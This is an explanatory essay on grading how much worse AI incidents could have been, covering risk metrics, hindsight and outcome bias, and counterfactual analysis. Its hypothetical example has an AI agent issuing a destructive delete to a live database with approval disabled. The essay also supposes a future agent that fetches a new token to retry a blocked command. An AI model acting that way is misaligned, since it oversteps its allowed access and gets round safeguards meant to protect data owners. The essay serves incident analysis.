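# Estimating how much worse an AI incident could have been

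## What the question means and why the harm done is a poor answer

To estimate how much worse an incident could have been, an analyst starts from an event that did little or no damage, works out what else could have followed, and judges how likely each outcome was. Aviation, nuclear power and insurance have methods for this kind of safety analysis. The need is newer in AI. It is most pressing for agents, which are programs built on a language model that carry out tasks by sending commands to other software, because an agent can do something dangerous without causing any damage.

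In a hypothetical case, a company tells an AI agent to clear out some test data, but the agent sends a delete command to the live customer database instead. Normally a person has to approve such a command, but someone had switched the approval step off. The command fails, and the company loses nothing, only because the agent's access token, a temporary credential that the database checks before it runs a command, had expired that morning.

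This event scores zero when measured by the harm done, the same as a day on which the agent cleared the right data, though few people who run databases would treat the two days alike.

### Terms

An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or could have caused it. A near miss, such as the failed deletion, is an incident that could have caused serious harm but did not. Actual severity is the harm that occurred. Counterfactual severity is the harm that could have followed from the same event, together with the probability of each outcome where someone can estimate it. The failed deletion's actual severity is zero, and the question is how high its counterfactual severity is.

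A safeguard is a measure that someone put in place to prevent or limit harm, and people can test how reliable it is. Luck is a circumstance that prevented or limited harm without being intended to, and that nobody can count on next time. The approval step was a safeguard, but it was off. The expired token was, at least at first glance, luck, because nobody chose its expiry date to stop a deletion, and if the same command had run a day earlier, the token would still have been valid.

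Other writers define these terms differently, which matters when comparing reports. The OECD, whose definitions many governments draw on, reserves "AI incident" for events that led to actual harm. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), which set out the OECD's scheme, defines an "AI hazard" as an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to such harm, and includes near misses in that category. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) keeps both definitions. The failed deletion is therefore a hazard in OECD terms. "AI hazard" is also broader than "near miss" because it covers standing circumstances. For example, an agent running with its approval step off would qualify even if it had not yet sent a command.

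*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) uses "incident" for both harm events and near misses, and notes that the field had reached no consensus on the word. The AI Incident Database, a nonprofit collection, also covers both in practice. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) reports that it held more than 1,200 incidents "of harm or near misses". Incident counts from that database therefore measure something different from counts under the OECD definition.

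### Worst imaginable, credible worst, and expected

Someone who asks how bad an incident could have been may be asking any of three questions, and much disagreement about near misses comes from people answering different ones without noticing.

One possible meaning is the worst imaginable outcome. For example, the deletion goes through, every backup turns out to be corrupt, the customers include hospitals, and patients die because their records are gone. All of this is possible, but a determined person can tell a similar story about almost any incident, even a trivial one, so the worst imaginable outcome does little to separate dangerous incidents from harmless ones.

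The credible worst case is the worst outcome that needs no further far-fetched assumption. Emergency planners use a similar concept. In the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), a "reasonable worst-case scenario" is the worst plausible version of a risk after planners exclude highly unlikely extremes. For a pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen, they assume that half the population falls ill but allow that the true share could be higher. A credible worst case is therefore a level to plan for, and the actual outcome can exceed it.

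In the credible worst case for the failed deletion, the token is still valid and the live customer records are deleted. Only one small fact has to change. It is harder to say whether the worst case should also include a failed backup. That depends on how often the company's backups fail to restore, which the company can test, and until it does, reasonable people may disagree.

Two incidents can have the same credible worst case but very different chances of reaching it. One may have almost reached it, while the other still had four sound barriers in the way. Hong Kong's air accident investigation body, the AAIA, therefore first asks whether an incident could credibly have escalated into an accident, and then asks how many defences remained and how robust they were. It classes an incident as serious only if there was a credible route to an accident and few or no defences remained.

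The remaining answer is the probability-weighted harm, or expected harm. It takes in all the outcomes, the harmless ones included, and weights each by its chance:

$$E[L \mid e] = \sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i \, L_i$$

Here $e$ is the event that took place, $L_i$ is the loss under outcome $i$, and $p_i$ is the probability of that outcome given the event. The probabilities add up to one. The formula multiplies the loss in each way the event could have ended by the probability of that ending, then adds up the results.

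The upright bar means "given" and marks a conditional probability, which is the chance of one thing once another is known to have happened. A driver's chance of crashing today is tiny, but it is much larger given that the brakes have failed. For the agent, the condition is that it has already sent a delete command to a live database with the approval step off, so the probability doesn't measure how often agents do that. Engineering textbooks such as TU Delft's *Definition of Risk* generally give the probability over a period of time, so the expected loss is in, say, euros per year. The formula above gives a loss per event, which an analyst must multiply by the number of such events expected in a year to get a yearly figure.

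Expected harm is convenient because it is a single number, but that number doesn't show how likely or how severe each possible outcome is. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, the paper from which much of modern risk analysis takes its definitions, objected to the common definition of risk as probability times consequence. A certain loss of $10,000 and a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $10 million have the same expected value, but only the second can bankrupt a small company. Kaplan and Garrick define risk as the full list of scenarios, each with its probability and consequence. The expected value summarizes that list, and anyone who reports it should also report the list.

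Kaplan and Garrick added two refinements that an AI incident will often call for. The first is to keep a separate tally for each kind of harm when the kinds do not convert easily into one another, such as lost money and exposed medical records. The second is to add one extra entry for everything the analyst has not thought of, because no list of scenarios is ever complete. That entry gets a probability like the rest, which forces the analyst to estimate how likely the missing scenarios are.

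### One outcome is one draw

The possible outcomes and their probabilities form a distribution, and what happened is a single draw from it, so the harm done is a poor guide. TU Delft's *Probabilistic Risk Analysis* has a worked example of a bridge with a 75% chance of no damage and a 25% chance of damage of 50,000 or more. Someone who looked at one such bridge would probably find it unharmed and, from that alone, put the loss at zero, although the expected damage is at least 12,500.

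A harmless ending is weak evidence that an event was low-risk. Suppose one kind of event has a 1% chance of ending in disaster and another has a 50% chance. The first ends harmlessly 99% of the time and the second half the time. For an observer who doesn't know which kind occurred, a harmless ending only about doubles the odds that it was the safer kind, even though the other kind is fifty times as likely to end in disaster.

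Aviation has real cases of incidents that did little harm but could plainly have done much more. In July 2017 a Boeing 737 took off from Belfast with its engines at about 60% of their maximum rated thrust, because the flight computer was using an outside air temperature of −52°C instead of the actual 16°C. The aircraft left the ground at the extreme end of the runway, struck a light 36 centimetres tall, and flew on to Corfu undamaged. The broken light was the only harm done. The AAIB's *30 years of investigating Serious Incidents* (2025), a review by Britain's air accident investigators, attributes the escape to the gentle terrain and the lack of obstacles beyond the runway. If an engine had failed at a critical moment in the take-off, the result could have been catastrophic.

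The chance that the agent's command would work depends on what the person estimating it knows. Given that the token had expired, the command could not have worked, so someone could correctly object that its chance of success was zero and that no other outcome was possible. But that chance is zero only for someone who knows about the token. Kaplan and Garrick distinguished frequency, the result of repeated trials, from probability, a measure of what somebody knows. Their example was a man in Los Angeles who didn't know there was a rattlesnake in his mailbox. If asked whether it was risky to reach inside, he would have said of course not, and the people who knew about the snake would have disagreed.

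With full knowledge of the token, the probability of a deletion is zero. That number doesn't help, because nobody will know as much about the next event. A more useful estimate describes the event more loosely, as one in which an agent sends a delete command to a live database, no human approves it, and the token may or may not be valid. In principle, one could watch a thousand such events and count the deletions. But analysts have to choose how loosely to describe the event, and two who choose differently can get different answers from the same facts.

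### Who needs the rest of the distribution

Investigators need to estimate how much worse an incident could have been because accidents are too rare to be their only source of lessons. In *Learning from samples of one or fewer*, March, Sproull and Tamuz (1991) treated this as a general problem for organisations, which learn from experience but have very little experience of rare events. British air accident figures give an idea of what near misses can add. Between mid-2003 and mid-2023, the Air Accidents Investigation Branch carried out field investigations of 126 accidents in commercial and emergency-service flying, and of 279 events that fell short of an accident. The accidents led to safety recommendations in 65 cases and the lesser events in 116. Accidents were somewhat more likely to lead to a recommendation (about 52% against 42%), but most of the cases that led to one were lesser events.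 Near misses also often provide better evidence, because the aircraft is intact and the crew can explain what they saw and did.

Regulators have to decide which events deserve attention, and a rule that waits for confirmed harm will miss events like the failed deletion. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) applied a set of escalation criteria to ten AI incidents to see which would raise an alarm. One was a database exposure on a platform for AI agents. Its realised harm was 2 or 3 on a five-point scale, but exploitation of the weakness could have raised it to 4 or 5. A threshold of 4 on realised harm would have missed the incident, but a separate criterion for near misses caught it. Ten cases are too few to tell how common such gaps are, but this one shows that realised and potential harm can fall on opposite sides of a threshold.

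An insurer's claims record can mislead because it contains only the losses that occurred. In *Reimagining history* (2017), the London insurance market Lloyd's warned that when extreme events are rare, a lack of recorded losses can give a false picture of the threat, since it may be due to luck. Its example was an Air Canada flight that came in to land at San Francisco in July 2017 and lined up with a taxiway on which four full aircraft were waiting. The pilot broke off the landing about 30 metres above the ground. If the plane had continued for five more seconds, it would have hit one of them, in a disaster that could have involved more than 500 passengers. Because there was no collision, a claims history would not include the event. Insurers of AI systems have far shorter claims histories than aviation insurers do, so a few lucky escapes could distort their prices more.

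The developer of an AI agent faces the most immediate decision, whether to pause it. The developer can roughly work out the losses from a pause. The expected harm from carrying on is the expected harm per event times the number of such events likely before a fix is ready. If the last event did no harm and the developer uses that as the harm per event, the result is zero and any pause looks like a waste. Even when the expected harm is small, a developer might reasonably pause if one of the possible outcomes is irreversible. In the invented case, the developer has little time to decide, because somebody will eventually renew the token.

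## Keeping the known outcome from steering the grade

Whoever grades the failed deletion will usually already know that the company lost nothing, and that knowledge is hard to set aside. It can distort the grade through hindsight bias, which makes the actual outcome look more predictable than it was, and through outcome bias, which leads people to judge a decision by its result instead of by what the decision-maker knew. After a near miss, both biases lower the grade. The harmless outcome seems to have been likely all along, and switching off the approval step seems less reckless because no harm followed.

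### Hindsight bias

The founding experiments on hindsight used short accounts of events unfamiliar to the participants. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, Fischhoff (1975, reprinted 2003) gave Israeli students about 150 words on an event, such as the war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal, along with four possible outcomes. Some students read only the account. For others, the account ended with a sentence presenting one of the four outcomes as the true one. Fischhoff assigned these outcomes at random, so most of these students read a false one. All the students then estimated, from the account, how probable each outcome had been.

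Students who read no ending gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, and those who read that the British had won gave it 57%. In all 24 of Fischhoff's comparisons of this kind, people who had read an ending rated it more likely than people who had not, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. Reading that something had happened roughly doubled the odds people gave it.

A shift of that size could matter a good deal for a near miss. Suppose a grader who hadn't heard the ending would have given the deletion a 10% chance of going through, or odds of 9 to 1 for a harmless ending. If hearing about the harmless ending doubles those odds to 18 to 1, the chance of deletion drops to about 5%, and the expected harm falls by nearly half. The real drop is probably smaller, because Fischhoff found smaller effects for endings that people already considered likely, and harmless endings often are.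 The smallest effect in the experiment multiplied the odds by 1.2, which would lower the chance of deletion from 10% to about 8.5%.

The ending students read also changed which facts they considered relevant. The account mentioned that British officers had learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who read that the British won rated this fact's relevance 5.8 on a seven-point scale, while those who read that the Gurkas won rated it 4.1. Similarly, a grader who knows about the expired token may write at length about the company's short-lived credentials and say little about the missing approval.

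Asking people to disregard the ending barely reduced its effect. Fischhoff told 80 other students to answer as they would have if they had not known what happened, and they still rated the reported ending 9.2 points more likely than people who had not been told it. Another 94 students guessed how people without the ending had answered, and their guesses for the reported ending were 8.7 points too high. Neither figure was significantly below the original 10.8.

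Attempts to repeat the work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists three. Chen and colleagues (2021) repeated the experiment in which people try to ignore the ending, with 890 participants, and found an effect of d = 0.60. (d is the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.) FORRT records that they also repeated a related 1977 experiment with 608 participants and found d = 0.40. But Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, found no significant difference when they ran the 1975 experiment with 431 Brazilians after registering their plan. Their pooled estimate was d = 0.12.

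The third replication, Pinto (2024), also failed, though it may not be independent of the work by Seda and colleagues. Both looked for a link with depressive symptoms and describe the null result in almost the same words. The effect is probably real, but its size in any particular setting is uncertain, so graders should not correct for it by a fixed amount.

### Outcome bias

Hindsight bias changes people's estimates of how likely an outcome was. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked whether an outcome also affects how people judge a decision when they know the probabilities and cannot revise them. They had 20 undergraduates rate 15 medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to +3 (clearly correct). In one, a doctor performs a heart bypass that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but that kills 8% of patients.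 The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when the man survived and −0.05 when he died.

Across all the matched pairs, success raised the rating by 0.70. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether the outcome should count. Seven said it should not, yet those seven showed the bias too. Four of the eight believed they had ignored the outcome, but all four had rated the successes higher.

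Medical cases leave doubt about what the doctor knew, so Baron and Hershey ran another experiment with bets settled by a fair roulette wheel. People's ratings of a decision still depended on the result, even the result of a bet that the person had turned down. They rated a decision to take a safe $200 more highly if the rejected gamble would have lost.

The original study had only 20 students, so the size of its effect was very uncertain. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) ran a preregistered replication of the bypass case in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, with 692 people recruited online who each saw only one ending. The doctor's decision scored 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a death (d = 1.10). When the patient had made the decision, the effect was d = 0.77. Both effects are large, and the evidence for outcome bias is now much firmer than the evidence for hindsight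 bias in Fischhoff's design, though the replication covered only one scenario.

Only 44 participants in the replication thought that the outcome probably or definitely should not count, so most people outside a psychology laboratory may see nothing to correct. Those 44 still showed a bias of d = 0.64. Neither Baron and Hershey nor Aiyer and colleagues included a group that saw no outcome, so their data can't show whether success raises a rating, failure lowers it, or both. This gap matters for near misses, where the concern is that a good outcome raises the rating.

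Experts reviewing work in their own field show a similar effect. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, took 21 real cases in which anaesthesia had injured a patient. They wrote a second version of each case, changing only whether the injury was temporary or permanent, and asked 112 practising anaesthetists to judge whether the care had been appropriate. Each reviewer saw only one version of any case, according to Cooper's *Mortality/Morbidity Committee Reviews International Safety Studies*, which gives an account of a talk by Cheney.

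The share of "appropriate" ratings fell by 31 percentage points when a temporary injury was changed to a permanent one, and rose by 28 when a permanent injury was changed to a temporary one. The effect was statistically significant in 15 of the 21 pairs. Of these experiments, this one is the closest to incident review, because the reviewers were professionals working from a realistic file. But they were judging the quality of care, which is somewhat different from grading counterfactual severity, so the size of the effect may not carry over.

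### Why near misses reassure

All of these studies compared a good ending with a bad one. A near miss has a good ending, but its file also contains evidence that a bad one was close. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, found that the good ending mostly outweighs that evidence. They had people rate a project manager whose decisions ended in success, a near miss or failure. Participants rated the near-miss manager much like the successful one and well above the one who failed, although only chance separated the near miss from the failure.

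People's own choices showed the same pattern. In another experiment, Dillon and Tinsley gave two groups the same data on failures and gave one of them an extra paragraph about earlier near misses. That group was more inclined to take the risky option. Dillon and Tinsley argue that a near miss lowers the risk people feel, which they distinguish from the risk people calculate. A team could therefore leave the number in its risk register unchanged after the failed deletion and still grow more relaxed about running agents without approval.

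A near miss can also have the opposite effect, depending on how people read it. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) studied hazards such as hurricanes and distinguished two readings, which they called "resilient" and "vulnerable". People with a resilient reading saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, so they underestimated the danger of the next hazard and took fewer precautions. People with a vulnerable reading saw it as a disaster that almost happened and took more precautions. *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (Schneier, 2015) brought this research to a security audience. An article from AIHA, a US association of workplace health professionals, stresses that the two labels describe ways of seeing an event, not kinds of event. The failed deletion can be read either way. "Our access controls stopped it" is a resilient reading, and "the token happened to have expired"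 is a vulnerable one.

According to the same article, people find near misses reassuring far more often than alarming, but individuals differ. *A Polytomous Item Response Theory Model for Measuring Near-Miss Appraisal* describes a ten-item questionnaire, developed with 298 respondents, that measures a person's general tendency to react one way or the other. Scores helped to predict how individuals responded to a near-miss disaster scenario, so if a company always uses the same grader, its grades may reflect that person's tendency as well as the facts.

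The reassurance may come partly from how people imagine alternatives. *Counterfactual thinking and decision making* (Roese, 1999) reviewed evidence that people more often imagine how things could have gone better than how they could have gone worse. Thoughts of a better outcome tend to start when something has gone wrong or feels threatening, and they help people work out what to do differently. Someone who fails an exam, for example, thinks about the studying that would have led to a pass. A harmless ending doesn't prompt this kind of thinking. The failed deletion may appear in the company's logs as a single line recording a rejected credential, and an engineer who reads it has little reason to picture the database empty.

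Whether the episode seems to be over also makes a difference. Zhang and Covey, in *Past and Future Implications of Near-Misses and Their Emotional Consequences*, told 35 students about a football match in which one team narrowly missed a goal. When the miss came two minutes before the end, 76% thought the defending team would be in the better mood, compared with 39% when it came eight minutes after kick-off. A narrow escape apparently brings more relief when there is no time left for anything else to happen. The sample was small and the students were guessing at other people's moods, so this is weak evidence about risk grading. Still, it suggests some caution about marking an incident "closed" before it is graded, especially when the same agent will run again the next day.

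### When the outcome is fair evidence

A grader need not always ignore outcomes. Fischhoff allowed that some of the shift in his experiments might reflect real learning, because a reader does learn something about mountain warfare from a Gurka victory. Later evidence supports this view. Groß and colleagues (2023) found that hindsight bias appeared alongside better estimates of new quantities in the same field, according to *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating*, which set out to replicate their work.

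Baron and Hershey set out when an outcome says something about a decision. It does so when the decision-maker knew things that the judge does not. Suppose a regulator cannot see how carefully a company runs its agents. The regulator can update on an outcome $o$ with Bayes' rule:

$$\frac{P(\text{careless} \mid o)}{P(\text{careful} \mid o)} = \frac{P(o \mid \text{careless})}{P(o \mid \text{careful})} \times \frac{P(\text{careless})}{P(\text{careful})}$$

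The last term is the odds of carelessness before the outcome is known, and the term before it is how many times as often careless companies get that outcome as careful ones. Say the regulator starts with even odds, and incidents of a certain kind end in lost data 20% of the time at careless companies and 2% of the time at careful ones. Lost data then makes carelessness ten times as likely as care. If no data is lost, that term is 0.80/0.98, and the probability of carelessness falls only from 50% to about 45%.

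A grader learns less from the outcome as the incident file becomes more complete. If the file already describes everything that affected the chance of harm, such as the missing approval, the agent's permissions and how often its tokens are valid, the outcome adds nothing about how good the decisions were. The students in the roulette experiment knew everything that affected the chances, and they still let the outcome influence their judgments. Few incident files are that complete, and Baron and Hershey add that outcomes deserve more weight when decision-makers have a motive to mislead the people judging them about what they knew. A developer that reports on its own incident may have such a motive.

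An outcome can also be evidence about probabilities people did not know, as a card drawn from an unfamiliar deck is evidence about the other cards. But people do not seem to use outcomes this way. In Baron and Hershey's last experiment, 111 students imagined that a classmate was choosing decks for them both, with $20 each for a red card. In one version, the classmate drew from a deck of unknown composition, lost, and switched to an ordinary deck. The switch was sensible, since the black card was evidence against the unknown deck. In another version, the classmate drew from the unknown deck, won, and switched anyway, which made less sense. But the students favored the classmate who had won. After the wins, 13 students became more willing to let the classmate choose for them and 1 became less willing. After the losses, 3 became more willing and 12 less.

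### Grading without the outcome

The most direct remedy is to hide the outcome from graders until they have recorded their grade. For the failed deletion, a colleague who will not grade the incident prepares a file that stops when the agent sends the command. The file includes the facts that the database was live, the approval step was off and the agent held a temporary token, but not whether the token was still valid. The colleague also removes anything that reveals the outcome, such as the severity label, the ticket title and any record of whether customers were notified.

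The grader then divides 100% probability among a fixed list of endings. In this case, the command could fail, or it could delete records that the company restores the same day, restores only in part, or loses for good. The grader gives each ending a severity and signs the sheet. The colleague reveals what happened only after the sheet is signed. The grader may then revise the numbers, but has to name the new fact that justifies the change. That fact could be that tokens expire after an hour under company policy, but not that nothing was deleted.

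Graders who don't know how an incident ended can't be directly influenced by the ending. The groups that read no ending in Fischhoff's experiments were blind in this way, and none of them judged any ending inevitable. But a blind grade can still be inaccurate, and it leaves out any legitimate information the outcome carried, so the outcome has to be revealed afterward. None of the experiments above tested the full sequence on real incident files.

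A company can measure how much the outcome sways its graders by borrowing a design from Caplan and colleagues. One grader gets the file with its true ending, and another gets the same file with a different, plausible ending, in this case that the agent deleted the records. If the file is complete, both graders should arrive at about the same counterfactual severity. A single pair proves little, because two people may disagree for many other reasons. Over twenty or thirty files, with the endings assigned at random, a consistent gap would mean that the endings are affecting the grades. It could also mean that the files are too thin and graders are using the endings to fill in what is missing. The graders should know that some endings are false, and the company should keep the altered files out of the incident record. Caplan and colleagues used this design to detect bias and did not test whether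 it reduces bias. Averaging the two grades might offset some of the effect, but that is a guess.

A dated record of the grader's probabilities, written beforehand, protects against faulty memory. In early 1972 Fischhoff and a colleague, Ruth Beyth, asked people to estimate the chances of various events during President Nixon's coming trips to China and the Soviet Union. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, the same people tried to recall their estimates. They remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened, and lower ones to events they believed had not.

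A written forecast may not change how obvious the result feels afterwards. *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias* (Rubin) summarises a study by Blank and colleagues (2026), which asked 351 researchers at conferences how expected their own results seemed. Researchers who had registered their studies in advance gave much the same answers as those who had not (correlation −0.01). The researchers had chosen whether to register, so this was not a controlled test, but it does not support the idea that a written forecast cures hindsight bias. A company should treat the forecast sheet as a record to consult and not expect it to change how graders think.

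Often there is no time for any of this, or everyone already knows how the incident ended. Fischhoff's results give little reason to rely on simply telling graders to ignore the outcome, although in research on how people judge auditors accused of negligence, awareness of the problem and fairly light instructions did seem to counteract the effect of knowing it. A more targeted prompt is to have graders consider the decision-maker's reasons before they judge. Aiyer and colleagues report that Sezer and colleagues (2016) found that drawing attention to people's intentions first reduced outcome bias, and they also cite work suggesting that senior staff are less prone to it. For the failed deletion, the grader would start by reading why someone switched off the approval step and what that person believed the agent could reach.

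Graders can also write out at least one worse ending before they choose a number, since few people will do so unprompted. The evidence that this helps is indirect. Roese cites an experiment in which student pilots landed better in a simulator after thinking through how earlier attempts could have gone differently. Graders may also overshoot, because a vivid, detailed story of disaster can seem more probable than it is.

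The report's wording affects its readers as much as its author. Dillon-Merrill (2020), the Dillon of the near-miss studies, argues that figures on cost and probability may not be enough to prompt action, because people weigh the same figures differently depending on the near misses they have lived through. Adding information about the harm that was possible may help people who were reassured by a near miss. "The command failed because the token had expired that morning, and no approval step was in place" helps readers see the near miss as a sign of vulnerability. "Access controls blocked the command" is also accurate, but readers are more likely to find it reassuring.

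If several people grade together, they should each write down their numbers before they talk. When past near misses have reassured some members of a group and alarmed others, it is unclear which view will prevail, and Dillon-Merrill left that question open in the version of the article on PreventionWeb. Writing the numbers down separately at least keeps a record of the alarmed view if the group settles on the reassured one.

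## Choosing what to change and what to hold fixed

Even unbiased graders can disagree about the failed deletion because they imagine different alternatives. One might imagine that the token was valid, another that the agent also had access to the backups, and a third that the same agent was running at a hundred companies. The question "How much worse could it have been?" has no definite answer until someone specifies what may vary and what stays fixed.

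Two estimates for the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014 differ widely because they hold different things fixed. Lloyd's imagined a civil war in Liberia or Sierra Leone at the time, which would have made quarantines very hard to enforce. It put the chance of such a war at 50%, because one or the other country had been at war for half of the previous 25 years. Gordon Woo, a catastrophe modeller who co-wrote the Lloyd's report, later estimated a 1% to 3% chance that the epidemic itself would have set off civil disorder and then spread out of control (*Ecological impact on pandemic risk in the 21st century*, 2021). Woo's estimate covers more steps, but it also starts from the fragile peace that existed in 2014. The Lloyd's estimate allows for political conditions across the previous 25 years, although both countries' wars had ended by 2003.

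### What an analyst can vary

For an AI incident, the main choices are these:

| What changes | Example from the failed deletion | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | The agent sends the command a day earlier | How much depended on when it happened? |
| Target | The command reaches a different database | How much depended on what the agent happened to hit? |
| User intent | Someone wants the records gone | What could an attacker do with the same weakness? |
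| Number of copies | Ten companies run the same agent with the same settings | How large is the total harm if the fault is common? |
| Permissions | The token also opens the backups | How much worse would broader access make it? |
| Safeguards | The approval step is on, or another safeguard is off too | How much protection does each safeguard give? |
| Capability | A newer model gets the same task | Will the next model make such events better or worse? |

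Timing is often the easiest change to defend, because an analyst can sometimes show that the event was just as likely at another hour. In 1986 the Hotel New World in Singapore collapsed at 11:25 in the morning, trapping 50 people, 33 of whom died. *Modeling Downward Counterfactual Events* (2020) treats every hour as equally likely, since the badly designed building had already stood for 15 years. If it had collapsed between 7 pm and midnight, when the restaurant was open, hundreds could have died. The paper estimates a 25% chance of a collapse at a busier time that weekend.

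Changing the intent behind an incident has wider effects, because it also changes the odds of everything else. Woo, in *Counterfactual Disaster Risk Analysis*, suggests treating any accidental error as one that someone could have made on purpose. His example is the 2010 gas pipeline explosion in San Bruno, California, which began when maintenance work cut the power to a control system. A hacker could have cut the same power. But an attacker would also choose when to act. The agent's token may or may not be valid on an ordinary morning, and an attacker would wait until it was.

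The number of copies raises the chance of at least one loss most when the copies succeed or fail independently. Suppose one such delete command has a 50% chance of going through. If ten companies' agents each send one, and their tokens expire independently, the chance that at least one company loses its records is 99.9%. If all ten tokens expire on the same schedule and nothing else differs, that chance is still 50%, but if one company loses its records, all ten do.

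The analyst has to decide whether the safeguards that worked might have failed. The US nuclear regulator has a standing rule for this. It keeps the failures that occurred in the analysis and assumes that anything that worked could have failed at its usual rate.

### This event again, or next year's model

Changing the model's capability usually turns the question into a forecast. *Individual Causal Inference with Structural Causal Model* (2025) distinguishes counterfactual reasoning, which considers how a past event could have gone differently, from a broader kind of reasoning about alternatives that looks ahead to possible choices. "This event, again" is a question about the past because it keeps the model, the task and the company as they were and varies only chance circumstances such as the token. "This event with next year's model" asks for a forecast, and the outcome could be better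 or worse. A more capable agent might respond to the rejected command by obtaining a new token and trying again, or it might notice that the database was live and stop.

People would also treat a new model differently, perhaps by giving it more access. An analyst can assume they wouldn't. For a system that places advertisements, *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (2012) defends asking what would happen if users and advertisers did not react to a changed model, even though in practice they would. That is a fair way to isolate the model's own effect, but a company deciding whether to deploy the model needs to include the reactions. Developers can test part of the answer by replaying the incident with the newer model.

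How much worse an event could have been is easy to confuse with how bad it would be under later conditions. *Modeling Downward Counterfactual Events* takes an earthquake that people in Singapore felt in 1922 and moves it to the present, when the population is 5.7 million rather than about 418,000. The result is useful to people who write building codes, but it doesn't show how close Singapore came to disaster in 1922. An incident report should likewise list any estimate for next year's model separately and leave it out of the event's counterfactual severity.

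### Searching for worse outcomes

Woo's method, downward counterfactual analysis, is a search for ways in which a past event could have turned out worse. It rests on two questions: what change would have pushed the system towards disaster, and how likely was that change? In an early version, the analyst imagined the event as, say, 10% worse, looked for a path to that outcome, and repeated this until no paths were left. Such a search can become unmanageably long, so *Modeling Downward Counterfactual Events* added limits. The revised procedure has six steps:

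1. Choose a past event and record its circumstances and the harm it did.
2. Decide which changes are acceptable. In the strictest version, no change may make the event less likely than the original. A looser version sets a minimum, as a percentage of the original probability.
3. Decide when to stop, for example when the imagined event breaches a safety standard or reaches a certain number of deaths.
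4. Make one acceptable change.
5. Keep the new version only if it is worse than the last one kept.
6. Stop if it meets the condition from step 3. Otherwise, go back to step 4.

The change can also be the removal of a misfortune. When Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines erupted in 1991, a typhoon was passing over the same island. In a simulation that moved the eruption a few days earlier, without the typhoon, ash at Singapore's airport reached over five times the no-fly concentration, so the storm had apparently protected the city.

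Woo's most detailed example of a single event is MERS, a coronavirus disease first identified in Saudi Arabia in 2012, which killed about a third of the people with reported infections. In 2015 a man brought it from the Middle East to South Korea. The outbreak reached 186 confirmed cases and 38 deaths, and five superspreading events accounted for 83% of the cases. The virus mutated as it spread, but the new form attached less well to human cells. Woo changes the effect of that mutation, so that the virus attaches better and spreads more easily between people.

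Woo estimated the chance of the MERS alternative using an analysis of MERS transmission by Breban and colleagues (2013). If another initial patient had infected eight or more people, there would have been a 5% chance that each case led on average to more than one other, enough for an epidemic to sustain itself. If that patient had infected only a few people, Woo put the chance at 1%, so his estimate for the MERS alternative was 1% to 5%. He made similar estimates for SARS, two strains of bird flu and Ebola. From all five, he derived a 5% to 20% chance of a pandemic far deadlier than COVID-19 between 2000 and 2019, equivalent to one every 100 to 400 years.

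One weakness of the MERS estimate is that the imagined change is a mutation, but the probability comes from a calculation of how many people a patient infects. That calculation does not measure how often the virus mutates in the dangerous direction, so the true chance could lie well outside Woo's range.

The scenario was still useful as a warning. Woo and Johnson (2023) argue that the world would have been better prepared for COVID-19 if people had paid attention to it in 2015. They wrote with hindsight, but Lloyd's had published a scenario about a more contagious form of MERS, "MERS+", in 2017, two years before COVID-19 emerged, while British planners were still preparing only for influenza. This is one success from a report with many scenarios, so it doesn't show how often the method gives a good warning.

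### Predicting what one change would do

Downward counterfactual analysis identifies alternatives, but it has no general procedure for working out what would have followed from each. The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed one for causal models, which describe explicitly what affects what. The analyst infers the background conditions from what happened, changes one thing and holds the rest fixed, then uses the model to predict the result.

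In the failed deletion, the token was either valid or expired, and the records were either deleted or kept. Imagine 100 companies with the same setup, whose databases differ in ways the analyst cannot see:

| Background condition | Valid token | Expired token | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something else blocks the command, such as a read-only setting | Kept | Kept | 30 |
| The token check decides | Deleted | Kept | 50 |
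| The token check is broken and lets everything through | Deleted | Deleted | 20 |

In the real event, the token had expired and the company kept its records. That rules out the 20 companies with a broken check, because they would have lost their records even with an expired token. Of the remaining 80, 50 would have lost their records with a valid token, so the chance that a valid token would have led to a deletion is 50/80, or 62.5%.

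Pearl named this quantity the probability of necessity. It is the chance that an outcome would not have occurred without a particular factor, given that both did occur:

$$PN = P(Y_{x'} = y' \mid X = x,\; Y = y)$$

Here $x$ is the expired token and $y$ is the survival of the records. $Y_{x'}$ is what would have happened with a valid token, $x'$, and $y'$ is a deletion. For a new event at a randomly chosen company, a valid token would lead to a deletion 70% of the time. The figure for the past event is lower because the rejected command is evidence that this company's token check works. If the logs also show that the database accepted other changes in the same minute and that nothing else would have blocked the command, we can rule out the first 30 companies as well, and the probability of necessity rises to 100%.

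A company will rarely know the background conditions in such detail, but it may be able to test how often the records survive with each kind of token. In the example, they survive 80% of the time with an expired token and 30% of the time with a valid one. If expiry is unrelated to the background conditions, and an expired token never causes a deletion that a valid one would have prevented, then

$$PN = \frac{P(y \mid x) - P(y \mid x')}{P(y \mid x)} = \frac{0.80 - 0.30}{0.80} = 62.5\%$$

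Without the second assumption, the same test results show only that the answer lies between 62.5% and 87.5%.

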